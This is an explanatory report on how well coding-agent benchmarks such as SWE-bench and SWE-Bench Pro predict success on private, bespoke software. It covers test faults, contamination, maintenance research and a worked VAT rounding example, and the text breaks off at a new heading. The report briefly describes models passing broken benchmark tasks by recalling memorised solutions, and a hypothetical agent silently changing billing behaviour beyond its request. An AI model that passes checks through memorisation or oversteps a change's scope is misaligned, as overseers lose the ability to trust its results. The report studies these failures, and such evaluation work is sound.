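# Evaluating coding agents on changes to existing, bespoke software systems

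## Bespoke systems, coding agents and the question of prediction

A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. Given a written request, such as a bug report, it searches the program's source code, edits it, runs it and returns the result. Most paid programming work changes existing software, much of which is private and full of local rules. A company considering an agent therefore wants to know how well it will do on the company's own code. The company can easily look up the agent's results on a benchmark, a fixed collection of programming tasks with a standard grading method, but those tasks usually come from public code.

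Benchmark scores have become very high. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran eleven systems on 642 tasks; the best resolved 99.4% of them and the weakest 87.2%. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 tasks in mature enterprise repositories, each with a full product requirement document. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, met all the requirements in 14.0% of these tasks, though it resolved 95.5% of those in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The two sets of tasks differ in kind, so the figures do not contradict each other, but the SWE-Bench Pro V2 score would have given a manager a poor idea of how the model would do on the enterprise tasks.

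### How agents get their scores

A repository holds a program's source code and the history of changes to it. To change the program, a developer usually opens a pull request, a proposed set of edits that colleagues review before somebody merges it into the shared code. Most repositories also contain automated tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. For example, a test of a tax function might input £100.00 and fail unless the result is £20.00. Tests are easy to rerun after every edit, but they check only what somebody thought to write a test for.

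Benchmarks also use this machinery. *SWE-bench* (2023), the model for many later benchmarks, has 2,294 tasks made from past changes to public projects, and uses tests to judge an agent's changes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes those tests. It normally refers to a single attempt at each task, as in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which can make an agent whose results vary from run to run look more reliable than it is. For example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³) (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*).

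A coding agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its language model. The scaffold is the software that supplies tools, keeps context and makes the model's requests; Claude Code is an example. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and concluded that a model's name alone is an incomplete unit of comparison. How much the scaffold matters depends on the model. When Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each, GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, while Inkling scored between 84.1% and 91.6%. They report every result for a combination of model, reasoning effort and scaffold, and a company that changes any of the three is using a different system from the one tested.

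"Harness" has a less settled meaning. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that prepares tasks, starts agents and checks results, and "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) instead defines the scaffold as the model's instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness as the loop that calls the model. "Harness" on its own is best kept for the evaluation infrastructure.

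### Existing, old, private and bespoke

People who doubt that benchmark scores carry over to real work tend to call real code "legacy", "enterprise" or "brownfield". These words conflate four properties that can occur separately.

An existing system is software already in use, whose behaviour other people or programs rely on. In a greenfield task, by contrast, the agent starts from an empty or nearly empty workspace. An old system, or legacy system, was written years ago, often by people who have since left. A private system has code that the public cannot read, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on it. A bespoke system is built for a single organisation and has its own structure, internal libraries and rules.

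The Python machine-learning library scikit-learn is an existing system and, at more than fifteen years, a fairly old one. It is also public and well documented, and its code is very probably in the training data of any large language model. A start-up's billing service, written last year, is private and bespoke but not old. These properties can combine in other ways. A small firm's web shop that follows every default of a popular framework is private but hardly bespoke, because the model was trained on thousands of similar shops, though not on this one's code. A government department's benefits calculator is bespoke but public if the department publishes its source.

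Each property causes different problems for an agent, so an evaluation that covers one may miss the others. With private code, the model can't draw on memory. An agent that reads code well can still fail on bespoke code, because the rule it needs is specific to that system. Deng and colleagues took 276 tasks from 18 proprietary repositories that they bought from early-stage start-ups. Scores on those tasks are evidence about how agents handle private code and possibly bespoke code, but they provide little evidence about old code.

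In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) defines a brownfield system as one whose repository is "no longer a complete description" of how it behaves. The missing part includes business rules, external constraints, guidelines that no tool enforces and the history behind odd-looking code. Osmani has long-lived codebases in mind, and age surely widens the gap between the repository and the system's behaviour, though a gap can open within a year.

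### A billing service with an unwritten rule

Suppose the start-up's billing service charges value added tax (VAT) at 20%. It works out the tax on each line of an invoice, rounds it to the nearest penny and adds up the results. It could instead add up the lines first and round once. Both methods are ordinary practice. HMRC's *VAT guide (VAT Notice 700)*, the British tax authority's manual, lets a business that issues invoices calculate the tax by line or on the whole invoice, but requires the business to round lines consistently. The payments company Stripe lets its customers choose either method. In Stripe's *Tax rates*, the tax on the same invoice is $95.46 when rounded by line and $95.45 when rounded by invoice.

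The start-up rounds tax by line because of a partner company that collects its payments. Every night the partner's reconciliation program recalculates the tax on each line, adds it up, and holds back any payment where the total differs from the tax on the invoice. The engineer who set up the connection knows this, but no document or test covers it, and the partner's program is in the partner's own repository.

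A coding agent now receives a request to add discounts on whole invoices. It takes the obvious approach of adding up the lines, subtracting the discount and calculating the tax once on what remains. All invoices, discounted or not, now go through the new calculation. The existing tests use round figures, such as an invoice with lines of £50.00 and £25.00, on which the tax is £15.00 by either method. The agent adds its own test, with a 10% discount on £100.00 and £18.00 of tax, and all the tests pass.

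That evening a customer buys three items at £10.33 each, with no discount.

- Rounding by line: 20% of £10.33 is £2.066, which rounds to £2.07, and three lines make £6.21.
- Rounding by invoice: 20% of £30.99 is £6.198, which rounds to £6.20.

The partner's program computes £6.21, reads £6.20 on the invoice and holds the payment. It does the same with every other invoice where rounding produces such a mismatch. These mismatches do occur. Zynk's *Rounding Issues*, a software vendor's help page, describes an order that comes to £307.00 by one method and £306.96 by the other, and recommends that both systems round the same way.

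The agent's arithmetic is correct, and a benchmark that graded the change with these tests would count the task as resolved. A reviewer might well approve it too, unless the reviewer was the engineer who set up the connection. Reading the repository more closely would have helped only a little, since the old rounding is visible in the code but looks like an accident. A more cautious agent could have left undiscounted invoices unchanged, or asked somebody. Under Osmani's scheme, the agent would not have worked alone, because billing is one of the "red" areas in which a person takes part in every step.

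### From a score to a forecast

Given an agent's score on benchmark B, what can one infer about its success on changes to system S? Success here means that the agent completes the change, the people responsible for S would accept the change, and nothing that others rely on breaks.

If every acceptable change passes the tests available for S, an agent's success rate on S is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that its change passes those tests and *q* is the chance that a passing change is acceptable. A resolve rate on B is at best an estimate of *p*, and the discount change is an example of a change that passes the tests but is unacceptable. Suppose one agent passes the tests on 95% of changes and 60% of its passing changes are acceptable, while another passes on 90% and 70% of its passing changes are acceptable. The first succeeds on 57% of changes and the second on 63%, so the agent with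 the lower test score is better. As test scores approach 100%, differences in *q* matter more, and a resolve rate contains no information about them unless *p* and *q* are correlated.

Even the estimate of *p* needs to be justified. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the standard inference in machine learning as going from a benchmark score to performance on randomly sampled unseen data, and says that any such inference needs assumptions to connect the two. Next month's changes to the billing service are not a random sample from any benchmark. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) writes about large organisations with many connected repositories and calls transfer from a public single-repository benchmark "an assumption to test rather than a default".

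In the theory of testing, construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. One task in the original SWE-Bench Pro concerned a program that lists the applications on a Mac. Agents followed the instruction and returned the name "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample", because the reference solution removed the ".app" ending and the instruction did not mention this. Failure on that task therefore showed only that an agent had not guessed an unstated requirement. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, 141 of them mainly because the tests depended on something the instruction had left out.

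Their usual remedy was to add the missing statement to the instruction. This makes the benchmark a fairer test of carrying out a stated request, but less like work on the billing service, where discovering the unstated rule is part of the job. Deng and colleagues had openly made the same choice in the original version, giving agents detailed requirements to measure implementation rather than the ability to resolve ambiguity. A high score on such tasks can be a valid measure of implementation but a poor measure of "software engineering". Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, make this point about the benchmarks that developers cite for their newest models. Seven of the eight with enough documentation to analyse report a pass rate, and skill at implementing changes does not necessarily establish an ability to maintain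 existing systems. They do not call any benchmark invalid.

Predictive validity is whether a test's scores forecast a later outcome. To check it, the start-up could record the benchmark scores of ten agents in January, give them comparable work on the billing service until June, and count the changes that were still running without repair. If the agents with higher scores had more such changes, the benchmark would have predictive validity for that system. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) uses a different outcome. It treats the resolve rate as the true result and examines how well a more easily obtained signal, whether the agent submitted any change, tracks it. For the start-up, the resolve rate is the easily obtained signal, and the outcome it has to predict is how many changes keep running without repair.

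A correlation in the start-up's data would not be conclusive either, because newer models are better at most things and almost any test might rank them in roughly the right order. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests for language models, therefore also considers incremental validity, which is whether a benchmark adds information beyond general measures of capability. There is little direct evidence for coding agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests take to reach a decision lies between repositories. This is a reason to measure locally, but it does not show whether local measurement predicts an agent's later results better than a benchmark score does.

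A benchmark can also rank agents correctly but misstate their success rates on S. Suppose two agents score 95% and 90% on B but complete 50% and 40% of changes to the billing service. The ranking is right, but anyone who relied on the scores when planning to let the better agent work unsupervised would badly overestimate how often it succeeds. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a well-known precedent in image recognition. Model rankings on the ImageNet collection of pictures carry over to many other collections, but accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar ones.

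It is less clear whether rankings of coding agents are as reliable. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined 134 public submissions to SWE-bench and found that the data are rarely enough to order submissions with close scores within the top ten. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, which tested models now long out of date, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public tasks and GPT-5 resolved 41.8%. On the start-ups' private code, GPT-5 resolved 15.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 only 9.1%. The 0.9-point gap on the 731 public tasks is well within chance, but the 6.6-point gap on the 276 private tasks probably is not. A start-up that relied on the public scores would therefore have treated the two models as equals, although GPT-5 was probably a good deal better on code like its own.

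## What software maintenance research says makes existing systems hard to change

Decades before there were coding agents, researchers were studying why existing software is hard to change. Much of their work concerns programmers who can read all of a system's code but lack what its original programmers knew. One example of such knowledge is the reason the billing service rounds tax by line.

### What the original programmers know

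In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the best-known account of this knowledge, Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how their program deals with its part of the world, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of something in this sense can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

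In one of the two cases Naur started from, a group of programmers, group B, set out to extend a compiler that group A had written. Group B had the annotated code and long written discussions of the design, and it sent its proposals to group A for comment. Several major proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. They
instead added patches that would have ruined a simple and powerful design. Group A's members saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

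The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The manufacturer's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on the system full-time since its design, and they relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the manufacturer, but they regularly had problems that the manufacturer's programmers could easily resolve.

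Naur concluded that programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that a stranger cannot do from its documents alone. Each has a counterpart in the billing service.

- They can explain how the program relates to the world. The tax on an invoice, for example, is also the figure that the partner checks every night.
- They can justify each part of the program. The service rounds by line because the partner does.
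- They can respond well to a request for change, because they see how it resembles what the program already does. They might treat a discount on a whole invoice as a discount on every line, which would leave the rounding alone.

Naur thought that programmers could never write all of this down. Changing a program well requires judging how similar the new demand is to what the program can already do, and he held that no list of criteria captures such similarity, just as none captures the similarity between two faces or two tunes. He also pointed out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour. All of these would pass tests of behaviour, but some extend the design naturally and others are patches that don't fit it, and only somebody with the theory can see the difference.

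In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it, much as one learns a musical instrument. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and he advised a new team in that position to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. He expected such cases to be rare.

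Two other classic accounts focus on the code. Meir Lehman's laws of software evolution, in his 1980 paper *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, are generalisations from a few large systems. One is that a program in use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. Another is that its complexity grows unless somebody works to reduce it. David Parnas argued in *Software Aging* (1994) that programs age either because their owners fail to adapt them to new needs or because people who do not understand their design adapt them badly, as happened to Group B's compiler.

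### How much a stranger can recover

The main objection to Naur is that a stranger can recover much of the theory from the code, its history and its tests. His own evidence doesn't rule this out. The compiler's documentation discussed the facilities that group B overlooked, so the case shows that group B failed to use a record, not that every record would have been inadequate. A coding agent that searches all the documents on every task might have done better.

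The argument about similarity also does not account for learning from examples. Computers now recognise faces this way, although nobody has written down the criteria. A language model trained on many programs may likewise have learned to judge which changes fit a design. Osmani finds in practice that agents infer "quite a lot" from code and advises teams to write down only what the code does not show.

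*Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (LaToza and Myers, 2010) gives some idea of what the code does not show. LaToza and Myers asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft which hard-to-answer questions about code they had recently faced, and sorted the answers into 94 distinct questions in 21 categories. For many of these questions, such as how a program got into a particular state, they could point to research tools that helped at least in some situations. They found no such tools for the largest category, the reasons behind code, which had 42 reports. Developers wanted to know why code was written one way and not another, and whether it was "intentional, accidental, or a hack". Anyone who notices the old rounding in the billing service faces that last question. The counts come from one company and depend on what respondents remembered, so they don't measure how often each question comes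 up.

The objection therefore succeeds against part of Naur's claim. Judging whether a change fits a design may be hard to put into words, but a capable reader can perhaps learn to do it from the code. The partner's rounding rule is the reverse: anybody who knew it could state it in a sentence, but no amount of skill will extract it from a repository that does not contain it. (Knowledge that an agent could get by asking a colleague is the subject of a later section.)

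### Time, questions and newcomers

Developers spend much of their working time understanding code. *Measuring program comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) recorded the computer activity of 78 professionals on seven projects over 3,148 working hours, including their work in web browsers and document editors as well as programming tools. It classified this activity as navigation, editing, comprehension or other. Comprehension took about 58% of the time, and senior developers spent a significantly smaller share on it than junior ones. The 58% includes reading tutorials, so some of that time went to learning general technology rather than the peculiarities of one system.

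*Asking and Answering Questions during a Programming Change Task* (Sillito, Murphy and De Volder, 2008) catalogues 44 kinds of question that programmers asked while changing code. The catalogue comes from observing 25 programmers in two studies, one of which followed industrial programmers making their own changes to code they already had experience with. The four groups of questions cover finding a relevant place in the code, learning what is connected to it, understanding how the connected parts work together, and understanding how whole groups of parts relate to one another. The last group includes questions about the likely effects of a change.

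Mistakes about such effects are a common source of bugs. *Developers Ask Reachability Questions* (LaToza and Myers, 2010) examines reachability questions, which are searches along the paths a program can take, for example to find everything that uses an invoice's tax total after the billing service has calculated it. Thirteen developers each spent an hour and a half on each of two changes to jEdit, an unfamiliar text editor with about 55,000 lines of code. They spent 68% of their time investigating and 14% editing. Half of the changes they implemented contained a bug, and LaToza and Myers could relate half of those bugs to a reachability question. In three-quarters of these cases, the developer had assumed a wrong answer without ever asking the question. The agent in the billing example made the same mistake when it changed the rounding of every invoice.

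In a survey of 460 developers, LaToza and Myers found that neither professional experience nor experience with the codebase made such questions rarer or easier. Developers do become more productive with time on a project. In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Zhou and Mockus found that the number of tasks newcomers completed per month levelled off within a few months on three small and medium projects, but took up to a year to do so on a large one. When they adjusted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising after three years. Newcomers also took on more central tasks as they gained experience, which may be why the questions did not seem to get easier.

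A coding agent often has no such period of learning. Osmani notes that an agent may work out how part of a system behaves but lose this understanding when the session ends, so the next agent has to repeat the work, as if Naur's team broke up after every task. For sensitive or poorly tested code, Osmani suggests a separate read-only investigation that produces a short memo covering, for example, callers, owners, relevant history and open questions, with a source for each claim.

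### Measuring local peculiarity

Some of what a newcomer has to learn is visible in the code, such as its names, internal libraries and habitual ways of doing things. Researchers can measure how far these differ from other people's code with a statistical language model, which gives a probability for each successive token (a word or symbol). For a piece of code with *n* tokens, a₁ to aₙ, the cross-entropy under a given model is

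H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The result is in bits per token. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the sum and a token with a probability of 1/8 adds three, so predictable code has a low cross-entropy. To measure peculiarity, one calculates H under a model trained on other projects and again under a model trained on the rest of the same project, and takes the difference.

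Suppose the billing service contains the fragment `tax += round_line(`, where `round_line` is the start-up's own function. The probabilities here are invented.

| Token | Model trained on other projects | Model trained on the same project |
|---|---|---|
| `tax` | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| `+=` | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| `round_line` | 1/1024 (10 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| `(` | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
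| Average | 4 bits | 1.5 bits |

The difference is 2.5 bits per token, and most of it comes from the one local name.

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) studied ten Java projects using simple models that predict each token from the two before it. Every project's code was more predictable (had lower cross-entropy) under a model trained on that project than under a model trained on any of the other nine, so this regularity was not just due to Java's grammar. *On the Localness of Software* (Tu, Su and Devanbu, 2014) found that predictions improve further when the model also keeps a running record, or cache, of token sequences in the current file.

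*Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?* (Hellendoorn and Devanbu, 2017) extended the cache idea to the directories around a file. A model trained only on other projects needed 3.94 bits per token. Adding the rest of the project to its training data reduced this to 2.32, and giving extra weight to nearby directories and the current file reduced it to 1.41. A figure of 3.94 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens, and 2.32 bits to choosing among five. These figures overstate how well the models predict code, because the researchers had replaced rare names with a single "unknown" marker. With all names restored, the best figure rose from 1.41 to 2.23.

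Today's language models are far stronger, so the absolute numbers are of little use for judging them. An agent also reads local files before it edits anything, which gives it much of what the cache provides, though it may still not follow the local conventions. The larger limitation is that cross-entropy measures only how unusual the text is, and code that looks ordinary by this measure can still depend on unwritten rules.

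### Recording behaviour before changing it

Michael Feathers's *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004) recommends characterisation tests for code that maintainers do not fully understand. These tests record what the code does now, whether or not that is what it should do. To write one, the programmer calls a piece of code in a test with a deliberately wrong expected answer, runs the test, reads the real answer in the failure message and makes that the expected answer. The test will then fail if a later change alters the result.

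For the billing service, a programmer could write a test for an invoice with three items at £10.33, using £0.00 as a placeholder for the expected tax. The test would fail and report £6.21, which the programmer would then enter as the expected figure. The agent's new calculation gives £6.20, so the test would have caught the change before any customer bought anything. However, this works only if somebody picks an input for which the two methods give different results, and £50.00 and £25.00 would not have revealed the change. A failing test also doesn't show whether the old behaviour was a requirement, a harmless accident or a bug, but it gives the agent or a reviewer a reason to ask. Osmani makes such tests a condition for letting agents change code of mixed quality.

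### Clean and messy code in an experiment with agents

An agent reads faster than a person and does not get tired, so findings about human maintainers may not apply to it. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested whether one possible difficulty, untidy code, affects agents. They built six pairs of repositories. The two repositories in each pair had the same architecture, dependencies and external behaviour, but one broke many more of the rules in SonarQube, a program that checks code for problems such as duplication and overcomplicated functions.

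Trivedi and Schmitt made three of the pairs by degrading clean private code. An agent duplicated logic, added dead code and merged small functions into larger ones, and their procedure rejected any step that broke the tests. For the other three pairs, an agent started with public code and fixed the problems that SonarQube had listed. Agents also drafted the 33 tasks, which Trivedi and Schmitt selected and edited. Most tasks involved the parts of the code where the two versions differed most, but six controls involved parts that were the same in both. The instructions described the required behaviour without naming any files, and hidden tests checked the result from outside the program. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs.

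Cleanliness made almost no difference to the share of hidden tests that the agent's changes passed, which averaged 91.3% on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones. The agent did better on the cleaner version in three pairs and worse in the other three. These figures don't measure whether it completed more whole tasks on the cleaner or the messier versions.

On the cleaner versions, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The reduction in input tokens came mainly from tasks that involved several modules, where it was 10.7%. In dense, complicated code, the agent used 1.8% more input tokens on the cleaner version because the clean-up had spread the same logic over more functions. Excluding the controls, the cleaner version needed fewer input tokens on 16 tasks and more on 11. Among ten identical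 runs, the one that used the most input tokens typically used about two and a half times as many as the one that used the fewest. The average reduction of 7% would therefore be a poor guide to how many tokens any particular change will need.

The largest savings seem to have come from code that was easier to search. In one public project, the clean-up had split two functions, each handling hundreds of lines of cases, into about ten named helpers apiece. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens on that task. Trivedi and Schmitt conclude that the principles that help human maintainers appear to help agents too. The evidence on humans is unsettled, however. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) found that function length correlates heavily with earlier measures of comprehension and may have distorted their results.

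The experiment used one model in one scaffold, and the researchers chose the repositories, built both versions and curated the tasks themselves. They also work for SonarSource, which makes the program they used to define "clean", though a finding of no effect on success is unlikely to help the company sell it. They did not check whether the agent's changes broke the repositories' existing tests, which is a serious omission for anyone interested in maintenance.

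The study was designed to largely exclude the difficulty Naur described, which is the loss of knowledge about a program's design. The instructions spelled out the required behaviour, often with scenarios, and the two versions of each system behaved identically, so tidying the code did not change any unwritten requirements. In real systems, disorder and lost knowledge often occur together, because people who do not understand a design often patch it badly. An agent that copes well with a messy copy of a well-understood program may still do badly on a program that became messy after its original developers left.

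## How benchmarks turn past code changes into graded tasks

Trivedi and Schmitt needed new tasks for their experiment, but benchmarks modelled on *SWE-bench* reuse past changes to public projects. The record of such a change often contains a request, the code before the change, a solution that the project accepted and tests for that solution. Every step in turning these records into graded tasks leaves out some work, including much that resembles work on the billing service.

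### From pull request to task

SWE-bench started with 93,139 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. It kept those that had been merged, edited at least one test file, and named an issue they resolved. (An issue is an entry in a project's list of bug reports and feature requests.) Of the pull requests collected, 11,407 (12%) met all three conditions.

This step excludes changes that have no tests and changes that nobody requested in writing. The published totals do not separate the two groups. The engineer who connected the billing service to the partner's program wrote no test for the rounding rule, so the change that introduced it could not have become a task.

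The researchers then split each remaining pull request in two. The edits to test files became the tests, which are hidden from the agent, and the other edits became the gold patch, or reference solution. The agent receives the repository as it was just before the pull request, along with the text of the issue, which averages 195 words.

Developers often settle what a change should do while discussing it. SWE-bench stores comments made before the first edits in a separate hints field, which its experiments did not use. It leaves out later comments because they could reveal the solution. If a reviewer asks for different behaviour halfway through, the developer will probably update the tests to match. The hidden tests then enforce a requirement that is missing from the agent's instructions. In many companies, these discussions happen in meetings or chat, so the repository has no record of them.

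The old code also has to run, so the researchers worked out by hand which version of Python and which libraries each release of each project needed. They ran the hidden tests once without the gold patch and once with it, and discarded the task if any step failed, which generally removed about half of the candidates. They also required at least one test to go from failing to passing. They then removed tasks whose tests used a function or class that the gold patch introduced, since an agent would have had to guess its name.

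| Project | Pull requests | Met the three conditions | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Flask | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| All twelve projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

About one in 40 pull requests became a task. Even among well-run public projects, the rate varied from one in 20 for Django to one in 221 for Flask.

Popular libraries are among the easiest software to rebuild, because strangers install them every day. Benchmark builders now usually package each task in a container, a copy of a program's working environment that should run the same way on any machine. Even so, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research group Epoch AI, the group runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in one well-known subset of SWE-bench, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure. The billing service would be much harder to package,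 because it depends on a database, on payment credentials and on a partner's program that the start-up does not have. Somebody could write a stand-in for that program, but it would check the tax line by line only if its author already knew the rule.

To grade an attempt, the harness applies the agent's edits to the old code and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so they check the requested change. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the patch, so they check that existing behaviour still works. An agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

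Half of the tasks have 51 or more pass-to-pass tests, which sounds thorough. However, these tests come only from the files that the original pull request edited, so an agent can break another part of the program without losing the point. As Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out, researchers who ran projects' whole test suites found that some passing patches had broken existing behaviour. (Whether maintainers would accept a passing patch is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

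### Why OpenAI adopted and then abandoned SWE-bench Verified

The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Some tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill, such as a vague issue or a test that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI therefore had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon made it the standard coding benchmark in their model announcements.

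The review made the benchmark fairer but narrower. Brand and Denain observe that it removed poorly defined issues that a model might have solved with more context. The remaining tasks had clear descriptions and unambiguous solutions, which they contrast with "the messy reality most engineers face".

OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. By then the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds:

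- Narrow tests, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, insist on a detail of the implementation. One task concerned pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- Wide tests, in 18.8%, check behaviour that the description leaves out. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The task description came from only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

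The pylint task is the kind that SWE-bench's filter for new names should have removed. The three engineers who reviewed it for SWE-bench Verified did not catch it either.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in a model's training data. All the frontier models it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Contamination makes faulty tests more misleading, because a model that has memorized a project's later code can meet a requirement missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when Django had added it.

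Estimates of how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty have grown over time. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated 5% to 10%, after inspecting 40 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faults in the 362 unaudited tasks. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated that 23% of tasks are faulty because of overly strict tests alone.

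Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read each task's instruction and hidden tests. Each model judged whether the tests would accept every correct fix that a competent developer who knows the repository might write after reading the instruction but not the tests. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 4, and a task counted as overspecified only if both gave it at least 3. To check the results, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the overspecified tasks' tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% now passed, enough to raise some leading submissions' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Some of the 61% are probably wrong patches, because loosening a test can let mistakes through. When the model had to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests also passed.

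### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. To build it, Deng and colleagues changed several steps of the SWE-bench procedure. They looked for consecutive commits (saved sets of edits) that together resolved a problem, and wrote the task description themselves from the commit messages, the pull request and any issue. A change could therefore become a task even if it was poorly documented, though it still needed tests. Engineers built the containers by hand, ran the tests several times to find unreliable ones, and dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. Deng and colleagues also excluded very small edits, and the gold patches average 107 lines across four files.

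The benchmark has 1,865 tasks. Deng and colleagues published 731 of them, from eleven projects, and left 858 from twelve other projects unpublished so they could later check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 are the start-ups' private tasks.

Deng and colleagues based the detailed requirements in each description on the tests and the gold patch. They also listed, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests would use, so that the tests wouldn't reject valid solutions. One task is to add Google Books as a source of information to Open Library, an online catalogue of books. Its requirements include a new function's name and file, which no agent could have inferred. They also state that new identifiers must be added to a record's existing ones and not replace them, which an engineer might well have worked out from reading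 the surrounding code.

The best score on the public tasks rose in eight months from GPT-5's 23.3%, in the first results from Deng and colleagues, to Claude Fable 5's 80.3%, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Part of this rise came from looser limits on the agents. The 23.3% matches a run of GPT-5 at medium effort with a limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under that limit and 41.8% in the later main results, which do not mention the limit. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 93.0% over five trials on Deng and colleagues' benchmark.

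By then OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. Agents with access to the repositories investigated each task before a researcher made the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers examined each task, and they found 249 (34.1%). The faults were mainly of four kinds:

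- tests that are too strict and enforce details the instruction does not specify;
- instructions that omit a requirement which the tests enforce and which an agent could not reasonably infer;
- tests that cover too little, so that incomplete solutions pass;
- instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

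Agents can pass broken tasks. If the 93.0% refers to the public tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 resolved about 680 of them. The engineers judged 249 of the public tasks broken and left 482 others, so even if the model passed all 482, it must also have passed at least 198 that were judged broken. Some tasks are easy to pass because their tests cover too little. On others, the model may have inferred the missing detail, guessed it or remembered it from training. The score does not show how the model passed, and only inference would help with the billing service.

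The public tasks now have two corrected versions. SWE-Bench Pro V2, from Dan and colleagues, contains 642 tasks. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, according to Aggarwal and Hu, starts from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revises 102 of them, 75 because a narrow test enforced, for example, an exact string or ordering that the task did not specify. Dan and colleagues say that SWE-Bench Pro Verified checked its repairs through trial runs by models, whereas they had a second engineer solve each task that had a corrected instruction, using only the new text.

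### When an unstated requirement is a fair test

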